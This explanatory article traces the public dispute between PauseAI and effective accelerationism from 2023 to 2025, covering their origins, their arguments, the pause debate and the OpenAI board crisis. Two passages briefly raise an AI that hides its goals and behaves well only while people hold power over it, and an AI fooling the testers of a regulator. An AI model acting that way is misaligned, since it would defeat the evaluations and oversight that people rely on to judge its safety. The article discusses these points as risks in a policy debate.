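# PauseAI and effective accelerationism: the public fight over slowing AI, 2023 to 2025

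## What were PauseAI and effective accelerationism, and where did they come from?

PauseAI and effective accelerationism are movements on opposite sides of the public argument about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. PauseAI is a protest and lobbying group that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members want governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems, at least until developers can show that such systems are safe. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc" (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter (now X) a year earlier. Its supporters want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little or no regulation.

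Many people in both movements expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. PauseAI's members fear that AGI could cause either outcome. Supporters of e/acc mostly consider that risk negligible and think delay would do far more harm.

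Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had a manifesto and a settled set of enemies ten months before PauseAI existed. This makes it hard to believe the common account that e/acc defined itself against PauseAI.

### Effective accelerationism, from May 2022

Four Twitter users introduced e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022, under the names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos became the movement's best-known voice, and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay on the movement in The New Atlantis, Jezos admits that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and several of its first readers asked what e/acc was.

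The founders of effective accelerationism told the story of its beginnings in a Twitter Space, a live audio chat, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit. A rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), is dated 3 March 2023. Jezos and bayeslord had got to know each other in similar chats, sometimes with only five or ten people at three or four in the morning, and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, is a large funder of AI safety work. It was popular, Jezos said, so "we decided to troll them a bit". Another regular, whom Jezos called Zesty, came up with the name as a play on effective altruism. According to bayeslord, the label spread partly because the founders never spelled out what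 it meant. He said they were too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" (LessWrong is a web forum where much of the AI safety debate took place), which left critics with little to attack.

The trolling also expressed a more serious grievance, which bayeslord traced to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how civilisation might survive technologies that make mass destruction easy. In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended a world government with total surveillance. The paper came to seem urgent, apparently around January 2022, because Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor later convicted of fraud, was gaining political influence. bayeslord worried that people with such ideas were about to get the power to restrict technology. So e/acc started as a quarrel over who would control new technology,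 six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AI a subject for the general public.

Verdon has since given a grander account. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said that every AI lab had been "a doomer lab" when he came to the Bay Area, and that he deliberately took the opposite extreme because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extreme positions. This account is flattering in hindsight, and the founders claimed much less foresight in 2023, but the opponent is the same in both versions.

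On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the closest thing effective accelerationism had to a manifesto. They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours growth and intelligence, and described capitalism as a form of intelligence. In a footnote, they acknowledged that Nick Land had made the same point about capitalism.

Most contemporary accelerationism draws on the writing of Land, a British philosopher. He describes capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and wants technological change to speed up until it overturns the existing order. In the Twitter Space, Masad and Andreessen summarised his view as saying that capitalism has ends of its own and people may be no more than its slaves. They also recalled a Marxist strain of accelerationism, whose followers wanted to speed capitalism up so that it would break. Supporters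 of e/acc also want acceleration, but they don't see capitalism as a threat. Masad said that for them it is a "thing that keeps giving", and Andreessen added that "it's actually good".

The contrast is real but less clear than that exchange suggests. Jezos and bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". So the good they have in mind need not be good for human beings, which is close to the part of Land's thought that people find frightening. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

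Others see hardly any philosophy in e/acc. The blogger XG (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, called it "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism", and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both EA and e/acc as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. XG's description seems about right for Andreessen. In March 2023 he argued that the economy had stagnated since the 1970s and that people badly needed more growth, an argument that doesn't depend on Land's ideas or on thermodynamics. He told the founders he wasn't sure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist.

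By September 2023, Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles on X, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). The New Atlantis lists other sympathisers, including co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" In Fortune's (2023) interpretation, he saw the affair as a fight between accelerationists and doomers.

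"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down. Both words are used loosely. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* defines "AI Doomers" as AI safety advocates in general, many of whom have never asked for a pause. "Decel" also came with the accusation that its targets wanted control. Jezos argued in the Twitter Space that slow, uniform systems are easier to control, so wanting deceleration is the same as wanting control.

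### The open letter and PauseAI, spring 2023

The call for a pause reached the general public in late March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly, and they also wanted new systems for auditing, certifying and monitoring AI. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Elon Musk. By its first protest in May, PauseAI (2023) put the number of signatures at over 27,000.

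Meindertsma turned the idea into public protest. He had first become worried about AI after reading Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Different work by Bostrom had alarmed the founders of e/acc, whom Meindertsma later opposed. Meindertsma thought that AI safety research was falling behind the growth in AI's capabilities, and he put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold to organise people.

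PauseAI's central demand is "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". To achieve this, it proposes an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Regulators would let developers train general AI systems only if they could guarantee safety, and deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

PauseAI demanded much more than the open letter's signatories, who had asked for a pause of at least six months. It wanted the pause to last until the safety of very powerful general AI systems could be guaranteed. In 2023 nobody knew how to do that, so the pause would be temporary only if safety research succeeded.

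Five people held the first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, over the lunch hour on 23 May 2023. The organisers chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. They thought this race pushed companies to neglect safety. In their press release, they argued that governments had to impose a pause because companies would not stop voluntarily for fear of losing ground to competitors. They thought a government acting alone would hesitate for much the same reason, so they called for a summit where governments could arrange to act together.

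### An organisation and a label

PauseAI grew into what it describes as one international entity, PauseAI Global, plus national groups that set their own strategy and typically have their own websites and legal status. Volunteer teams, each with a channel on the chat service Discord, do much of the work. The international body became a Dutch foundation on 13 February 2024 and has charitable tax status, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

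PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks it among the most prominent groups in the network, along with the British group led by Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher. Both leaders came from the EA and AI safety communities, though Elmore has become increasingly critical of them. PauseAI US both lobbies and protests, and said in a funding appeal that it does so to show politicians "that cooperation to simply not build AGI is possible", wording that goes further than a temporary pause. The group was also helping to develop a ballot initiative on strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence.

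PauseAI was small. On a donation page that seems to predate its thirteen-country protest of May 2024, it claimed that more than 1,000 people had joined and that it had held over 15 protests in seven countries. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a later London protest that PauseAI co-organised drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, far more than the group's protest the summer before. PauseAI Global could fund the British group only until the middle of 2026, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports no money in hand beyond that.

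Nobody could compile such figures for e/acc, because it had no organization to join. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, went looking for allies and found no "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". He found memes, blog posts and a loose network of people who had adopted the label. One e/acc gathering drew about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors, and a club night in November 2023 drew hundreds.

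PauseAI may well have had more people than effective accelerationism, at least if one counts only those who took some action. But people could join effective accelerationism just by adopting the label, which suited investors who already had large audiences and their own capital. PauseAI had to raise money and persuade people to protest outside offices.

The lack of organisation also left e/acc without agreed demands. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that it was about solving the dilemmas at hand, while the AI engineer Rohan Pandey spoke of carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Refuting Pandey's view therefore did not refute Davidov's. PauseAI, by contrast, had published a list of proposals that critics could examine one by one.

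### The "foil" story and the dates

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) formed in 2022, before PauseAI existed, so it cannot have begun as a reaction to PauseAI. Its founders' public appearances in March 2023, just before the open letter, also suggest that it was not mostly a joke before the pause campaign gave it a real opponent.

In the Twitter Space of 3 March, someone asked what policies the decels were proposing. bayeslord mentioned export controls, licences for training models, and limits on the specialised chips that AI needs. Chip controls worried bayeslord most because the supply chain is so fragile, but bayeslord did not think any serious opponent expected a government to shut AI down. Nobody mentioned a campaign for a pause. The speakers named their opponents as effective altruists, "AI safetyists", Bostrom, Bankman-Fried, and the rationalists, an online community around LessWrong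 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Eight days later, Jezos and bayeslord argued with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz for more than two hours on the Moment of Zen podcast, in an episode titled *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). One chapter covers the differences between e/acc and EA, another is titled "Why AI safety is the wrong frame", and the last is about the benefits lost to "doomerism". None of the chapter titles refers to a pause.

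The open letter calling for a six-month halt cut across the camps the founders had described. In the Twitter Space, Jezos had cited Musk as someone who understood the need to accelerate and had bought Twitter to fix the culture. Musk signed the letter within the month.

The account of the two movements as foils is partly right. In July 2022, before pause advocates had organised, Jezos and bayeslord were already addressing "proponents of deceleration", and PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, later asked for almost exactly that. E/acc may also have influenced the pause movement. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders, in a remark quoted by The New Atlantis, that they were "causing people to panic at non-profits and agitate for government regulation". But there is no sign that this motivated Meindertsma. The announcement and press release for the Brussels protest are about Microsoft,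 OpenAI and the race between AI companies, and neither mentions e/acc.

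## Why did accelerationists say slowing AI was wrong, and how did pause advocates answer?

Accelerationists had three main arguments against slowing AI. Jezos and bayeslord made one from physics and one from evolution, and Andreessen argued that delay would cause deaths. His argument is the hardest for pause advocates to dismiss, because they want to save lives too. They have to show that a pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, and some people who share their fear of extinction doubt that it would.

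### The "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". England studied how matter with a steady outside source of energy, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder).

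They built the rest of their philosophy on this. In their view, life copies itself because more copies use up energy faster. Intelligence also speeds up energy use, but on a shorter timescale, by helping living things find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism moves resources to those most useful to civilisation. They thought that if this is all one process, people should help it along and so follow the "will of the universe".

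The physics can't show that the universe favours a civilisation with more AI. "Exponentially" comes from a theorem that compares a process with the same process run backwards. A change that produces an amount of entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its reversal, where k is a physical constant. That explains why a smashed cup never reassembles itself, but the theorem doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use.

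Even if the universe did have such a tendency, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to assist it. A commenter under the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should return to the soil. Jezos and bayeslord could reply that the phrase is a figure of speech and that they really value growth and intelligence. Plenty of people value those, but then thermodynamics adds nothing to the argument. They could also say that resisting the process is futile, but then nobody needs to accelerate it, and a pause could do no lasting harm.

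Thermodynamics also doesn't determine the right speed. A log releases about the same energy whether it burns in an hour or rots over decades. The sun will shine for billions of years, so civilisation would lose a negligible share of the energy available to it if it paused for ten years, but nearly all of it if it hurried and destroyed itself. Someone who took the goal literally might well prefer caution.

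Jezos and bayeslord can answer this objection only if machines carry on after people are gone. They were comfortable with that because they had no allegiance to biological life. Some accelerationists, including Jezos, called themselves "post-humanists" and thought intelligence would have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They compared attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also told readers not to worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They gave no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the process they want to accelerate could end with machines that experience nothing.

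Andreessen (2023) disagreed with them on this point in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that the machinery of markets and technology "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it works for people.

### Variance and survival

Jezos and bayeslord also argued against regulation on the grounds that markets with high variance, where people try many different things, are better than central control at finding useful technology. This argument doesn't assume that the universe has a will. They based it on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

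In its simplest form, Fisher's theorem is that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness, where fitness means the number of offspring. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. If offspring take after their parents, three quarters of the next generation will be the more fertile type, and the average will rise to 2.5, a gain equal to the variance divided by the old average. If every organism had left two offspring, the variance would have been zero and selection would have changed nothing.

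Jezos and bayeslord argued that regulators make a society less adaptable when they suppress variety. They added that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and can make the whole system fail if their leaders are corrupt. Andreessen made a similar case, drawing on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who said that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

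These are decent reasons to distrust central planning of ordinary technology. The theorem adds less than they suggest, because it describes selection in a fixed environment. They wanted to show that variety helps a society cope with a changing environment, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show it.

A bigger problem is that trial and error works only if someone survives the errors. In the example above, the less fertile organisms don't harm the others. Likewise, when a startup fails, it usually loses its own investors' money, and other companies learn from the mistake. Pause advocates fear a failure that kills everyone, including people who were more careful, and leaves nobody to learn from it. Variety makes that kind of failure more likely. If each of 20 developers independently had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

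Greater fitness also does not necessarily improve welfare. A virus that spreads faster is fitter, but this does not benefit people. Among AI companies, selection favours those that attract the most customers and capital. In its complaint about Microsoft, PauseAI said the race rewarded companies for neglecting safety. If that is right, more intense competition would make AI more dangerous even as companies became fitter.

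### "A form of murder"

In his manifesto, posted on 16 October 2023, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is his best-known claim, and it does not rely on thermodynamics or Fisher.

The manifesto is mostly a series of short declarations that begin "We believe". It starts with what Andreessen calls "lies" about technology, such as that it takes people's jobs and ruins the environment. He then argues that everything good depends on growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are finite, so growth has to come from technology, and free markets are the best way to develop it. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in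 war.

In a section titled "The Enemy", Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He later adds central planning, cartels, "deceleration" and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He never mentions the open letter or PauseAI, which was then five months old. His target was a general attitude to technology, much older and broader than the campaign for a pause.

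The manifesto ends with an alphabetical list of 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, whose work Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. E/acc's founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first because Twitter handles are at the top. The list also includes Adam Smith, Nick Land, Friedrich Nietzsche and John Galt, the fictional hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, had already called the development of AI "a moral obligation" that June. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted alcohol banned during Prohibition in the 1920s and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI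 could kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win. He also counted some of the believers as bootleggers, arguing that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and compared the whole movement to an apocalyptic cult.

Regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, is a real danger, and a licensing system could well protect the biggest AI developers. The charge applies less well to a pause, because a halt to the largest training runs would hit the leading companies first, although it might also preserve their lead over newcomers. Campaigners may also be right even if they are paid. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen himself gets richer the more AI succeeds.

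Andreessen also addressed the danger directly. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster. But the AI that pause advocates fear doesn't have to be alive, only able to pursue an objective competently in a way that people can't stop. His question about what evidence would show that the fear is mistaken is stronger, because pause advocates want governments to act before a disaster, and it is hard to say in advance which observations should reassure them. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but thought Andreessen had mostly answered the question with insults.

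Several of Andreessen's critics liked technology as much as he did. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, fully agrees with the June essay on AI's benefits but disputes the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen in February 2023, published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's statements but objected to accelerationism on existential risk. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, endorsed it with a few reservations as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s.

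Ezra Klein was more hostile. In his New York Times column, quoted at length in *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), he accused Andreessen of ignoring the progress in solar, wind and batteries that public policy had produced. He also thought the manifesto's contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth and slow the future Andreessen celebrates.

Neither point addresses the claim about deaths. David Meyer responded to it in Fortune (2023) by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media similarly accused Andreessen of "fighting a strawman". Meyer's first question is a fair defence of PauseAI, which wanted to halt only the most powerful general systems and would have let work on a specialised tool for reading X-rays continue. But general systems may matter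 for medicine too, so a pause would probably lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented. Meyer's second question is more important, because a fair count has to include both those deaths and the ones AI might cause.

### What a pause would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows what that count involves. The figures are only an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a one-year pause delays medical and other advances and so costs 5 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive today, and extinction would kill all of them. Counting only those people, the pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

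5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625, or 0.0625 percentage points.

To break even, the pause would have to remove 1/160 of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, or 1/16 for someone who puts it at 1%. Even if we assume in Andreessen's favour that AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

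This doesn't make the case for a pause, though, because the size of the stakes settles very little until one knows whether a pause would lower the risk at all. If the risk is practically zero, as Andreessen believes, a pause can't reduce it by even the break-even figure. If a pause makes extinction more likely, it adds that danger to the deaths caused by delay. AI might also protect people from other dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, over ten times the break-even figure. But Alexander expected those dangers to take generations to become acute, so a pause soon would add much less risk than that, and he thought that short, well-designed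 pauses could help a lot.

### Doubts among people who fear extinction

Alexander was summarising a 2023 debate hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and they broadly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some limit, such as the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They would track advanced chips to enforce the ban at home, and refuse to export chips to countries that didn't join. Many of the participants had signed the open letter calling for a simple six-month pause, but the organisers could find nobody to defend that proposal.

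Alexander explained that one problem with a six-month pause was that companies might need that long to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, developers could jump straight to much more powerful models and lose the chance to find faults in weaker ones first. Alexander called this problem "compute overhang". Meanwhile, China or companies that cared less about safety could catch up with those that had paused.

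One answer was that the best time to pause may be just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers working on alignment (making AI do what people intend) learn more from advanced models. If China were two years behind, Western developers could pause for slightly less than two years and keep their lead. But they might not know how close the danger was or how far ahead they were.

David Manheim, one of the participants, preferred to pause until governments had set up a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small models quickly and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. This would make a sudden jump less likely, because developers would need approval for each large model and couldn't all rush ahead on a fixed date. The regulator wouldn't help if an AI could fool its testers, so people who expect that may want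 a total stop, which Rob Bensinger defended. Alexander doubted that a total stop could last more than a few decades, since better chips and training methods would eventually let people build advanced AI on a laptop.

Nora Belrose thought any pause would probably backfire. She expected researchers to move to illegal labs or to countries outside the agreement, where they would take less care, while safety research at home waited for government permission. She also feared war, and quoted Yudkowsky's advice to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Andreessen had cited the same proposal in June as evidence that the safety movement was extreme, and predicted that a ban would need a world government controlling every computer.

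Manheim replied that treaties have limited nuclear weapons, and that countries have agreed to stop using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In Manheim's view most treaties do some good even when they partly fail, and none has led to global tyranny. Alexander also found the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries refuse to sign them or they don't work, though a pause treaty could fail in the same ways. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons regardless, and Manheim conceded afterwards that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

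Elmore, who was already leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, answered that most of the public disliked AI and that campaigners should appeal to voters. Effective altruists had usually tried to work with companies and regulators instead. Public support could make governments more willing to negotiate, but it would not by itself bring China into an agreement.

Belrose also thought that alignment was going fairly well, because developers had managed to make language models behave, for example by training them to refuse to produce racist remarks. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes answered that an AI might secretly have other goals and behave well only while people had power over it. The participants never resolved this, but Belrose persuaded Manheim that most of their differences were "predictive, rather than about values".

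These objections are strongest against a short pause in one country. PauseAI wanted an international agreement with no fixed end date, which would answer several of them, but only if rival governments cooperated. An open-ended pause also faces Matthew Barnett's objection that supposedly temporary bans, including some on genetic engineering, had become permanent.

### Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought it mattered which technologies people sped up. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He called his position "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. He proposed speeding up protective technologies first, such as vaccines and secure software, so that society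 could withstand the dangerous ones.

Andreessen had also recommended using AI for defence, but he wanted companies to build everything else as fast as possible. Buterin trusted markets less, arguing that many are natural monopolies. Unchained reports that he worried e/acc's approach would lead to a monopoly on AI. Such a monopoly would also end the variety that Jezos and bayeslord prized.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised Buterin's essay for combining ideas that people often think conflict, such as going faster and maximising safety. Unchained was less enthusiastic, and suggested that d/acc could be seen as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism already common around Ethereum.

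Buterin was hopeful because people have repeatedly fixed the harm that technology caused, as they did with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But those problems did damage for years before anyone solved them, and people might not get a second attempt with an AI far more capable than they are. The defences would have to be ready first, and if they were not, Buterin's own reasoning would favour slowing the dangerous technology until they were, which is close to what pause advocates were asking for.

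## How did the two sides fight in public, and what did the word "doomer" do?

Accelerationists fought mostly online, with memes and insults, while PauseAI held small protests outside offices. The two groups rarely met. Accelerationists preferred to attack "doomers", a word that let them treat protesters, AI safety researchers, effective altruists and regulators as a single opponent. They sometimes applied it to the companies PauseAI was protesting against.

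### The Beff Jezos account

Verdon wrote as Beff Jezos in a deliberately cruder style than his own. In his 2026 interview with Manifold, he called Jezos an "instrumental character" in a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds". He thought policy follows opinion, so he wanted as much attention as possible. Long, careful posts took him a long time to write and few people read them, but he could write a hundred short ones in a day. He suggested his own opinions might be milder than the character's.

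This made the account hard to argue with, because critics who attacked an extreme post seemed to have missed the joke, while followers could still take the post seriously.

The account also flattered its readers. In *The Automation Race*, Roose quotes Verdon saying in a 2023 Twitter Space that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". Verdon wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". The villains were people who want to control everyone else's lives, whom he calls "hall monitors" in a transcript on diyhpl.us.

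Followers put "e/acc" in their profiles to show solidarity, according to The New Atlantis. At the San Francisco club night in November 2023, one banner read "Accelerate or Die", and another sign showed a neural network above the words "Come and Take It". Texan settlers put that phrase on a flag in 1835 when Mexican soldiers came for their cannon, and American gun owners have used it ever since. The phrase suits people who fear government confiscation. Even Altman replied to one Jezos post, "you cannot out-accelerate me".

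Forbes named Verdon at the start of December 2023, after its reporters matched recordings of his voice. By then he had left Google and founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. Forbes said his identity was a matter of public interest. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, replied that a man with an early-stage company and 50,000 followers had too little power to justify naming him, and that the "real targets" were Andreessen and Tan. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded that month, Verdon said anonymity had let people judge his ideas without knowing his job or status, and that powerful people now knew where to apply pressure. But he also said many AI executives cared what his community thought of their decisions. If they did, Forbes had a decent case for naming him, especially since his company stood to lose from restrictions on AI.

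The unmasking doesn't seem to have hurt the movement. Roose saw no loss of enthusiasm among its supporters, and Studio Dirt reported soon afterwards that the account had 67,100 followers.

### Who counted as a doomer

By the end of 2023, "doomer" and "decel" had appeared in the general press. Roose reported that accelerationists applied the words to people who worried about AI safety and to regulators. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) called people who wanted to slow AI for safety reasons "a favorite target".

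The people called doomers wanted different things. A safety researcher might work at OpenAI and hope to make its next model safe, a regulator might want the company to test that model before release, and PauseAI wanted the company not to train it. An accelerationist who called them all doomers didn't have to say which proposal was wrong or why.

Verdon counted OpenAI among the "doomer" labs because of its concern with safety, while PauseAI protested against it for racing recklessly towards dangerous systems. Both descriptions are partly true. Many people at the leading AI labs feared what AI might do and built it anyway, so calling someone a "doomer" because they fear extinction shows little about whether they want a pause.

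People used "decel" even more broadly. 404 Media applied it to Donald Trump, who has never been involved with PauseAI, in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

Some people accepted the label "doomer". Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is extremely likely to bring disaster soon, named his podcast Doom Debates. PauseAI instead disputed what the word implies, and says on its website that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. It cites no survey, but the claim is plausible for a group founded by a software entrepreneur. "Decel" is harder for PauseAI to reject, because it does want to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, though not technology in general.

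Accelerationists also used "doomer" to suggest that their opponents were unwell or dishonest. Verdon told Manifold that he asks worried people if they have an anxiety disorder, then said he was joking. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Andreessen's reaction to a residency for people who make videos about AI's dangers. Andreessen divided "AI doomerism" into an "inner party" living off "unaccountable dark money" and an "outer party" of young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. PauseAI's main donor, at least, is publicly known. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) identifies it as the Future of Life Institute.

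One of Verdon's two arguments against doomers was that their fear is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a future makes it more likely. The argument has some merit. He pointed out that vivid stories about human-level AI had helped persuade lab leaders that it was worth building. But he also told Manifold that the chance of disaster would fall a lot if people stopped thinking about it, whereas engineers prevent disasters partly by thinking about how they could happen.

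His other argument was better. He told Fridman that he asks doomers to trace the chain of events that would lead to disaster and put a probability on each step, and that he very often finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely. This is a fair request, because a chain of five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, has only about a 3% chance of happening. But there may be many chains. With 20 such chains, all independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 47%. Real chains share some of their steps, so the true figure would be lower, but finding an unlikely step in one chain doesn't rule out the others.

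### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the company's staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI announced his return. Many people saw this as a battle between accelerationists and decels. Andreessen celebrated it as one, and Pirate Wires blamed effective altruism for OpenAI's "near death experience".

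Accelerationists had some reason to link Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI in November 2023 to effective altruism and the push to slow AI. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board then appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. That September, Shear had said he wanted AI development to slow down a great deal, though not to stop.

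The evidence suggests that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him. Shear wrote that they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale later reviewed the firing for OpenAI, and according to the company's March 2024 summary, it resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only a summary, so it deserves some suspicion. But Toner, who had good reason to dispute it, also described a breakdown of trust. In a podcast interview that May, she said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also complained of inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so safety was relevant, but nobody has shown that the directors wanted a pause.

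Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and had asked the US Senate to consider licensing powerful models. If OpenAI was a doomer lab, as Verdon says, both sides in the crisis were doomers.

### Jezos against Leahy

The best-known debate of the period was between Verdon, appearing as Beff Jezos, and Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published the three-hour recording on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, and billed Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer". Leahy was not PauseAI's spokesman. A blogger who opposes e/acc wrote the most detailed account of the debate, so its verdicts need some caution, though anyone can check them against the recording.

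Leahy spent much of the time questioning Jezos, and they hardly discussed AI in the first hour. They began with whether society should ever ban a technology. One example was leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades, poisoning people, until governments banned it. Another was an imaginary method for triggering "false vacuum collapse", a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Someone who would ban that method has accepted that a technology can be too dangerous to leave to the market, and then has to explain why AI could never be that dangerous.

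They then asked whether growth is good in itself or only because it brings other things people value. Jezos briefly conceded that he valued some things besides growth and the capture of energy for their own sake. The concession mattered because a person who also cares about human survival may have to accept less growth to protect it.

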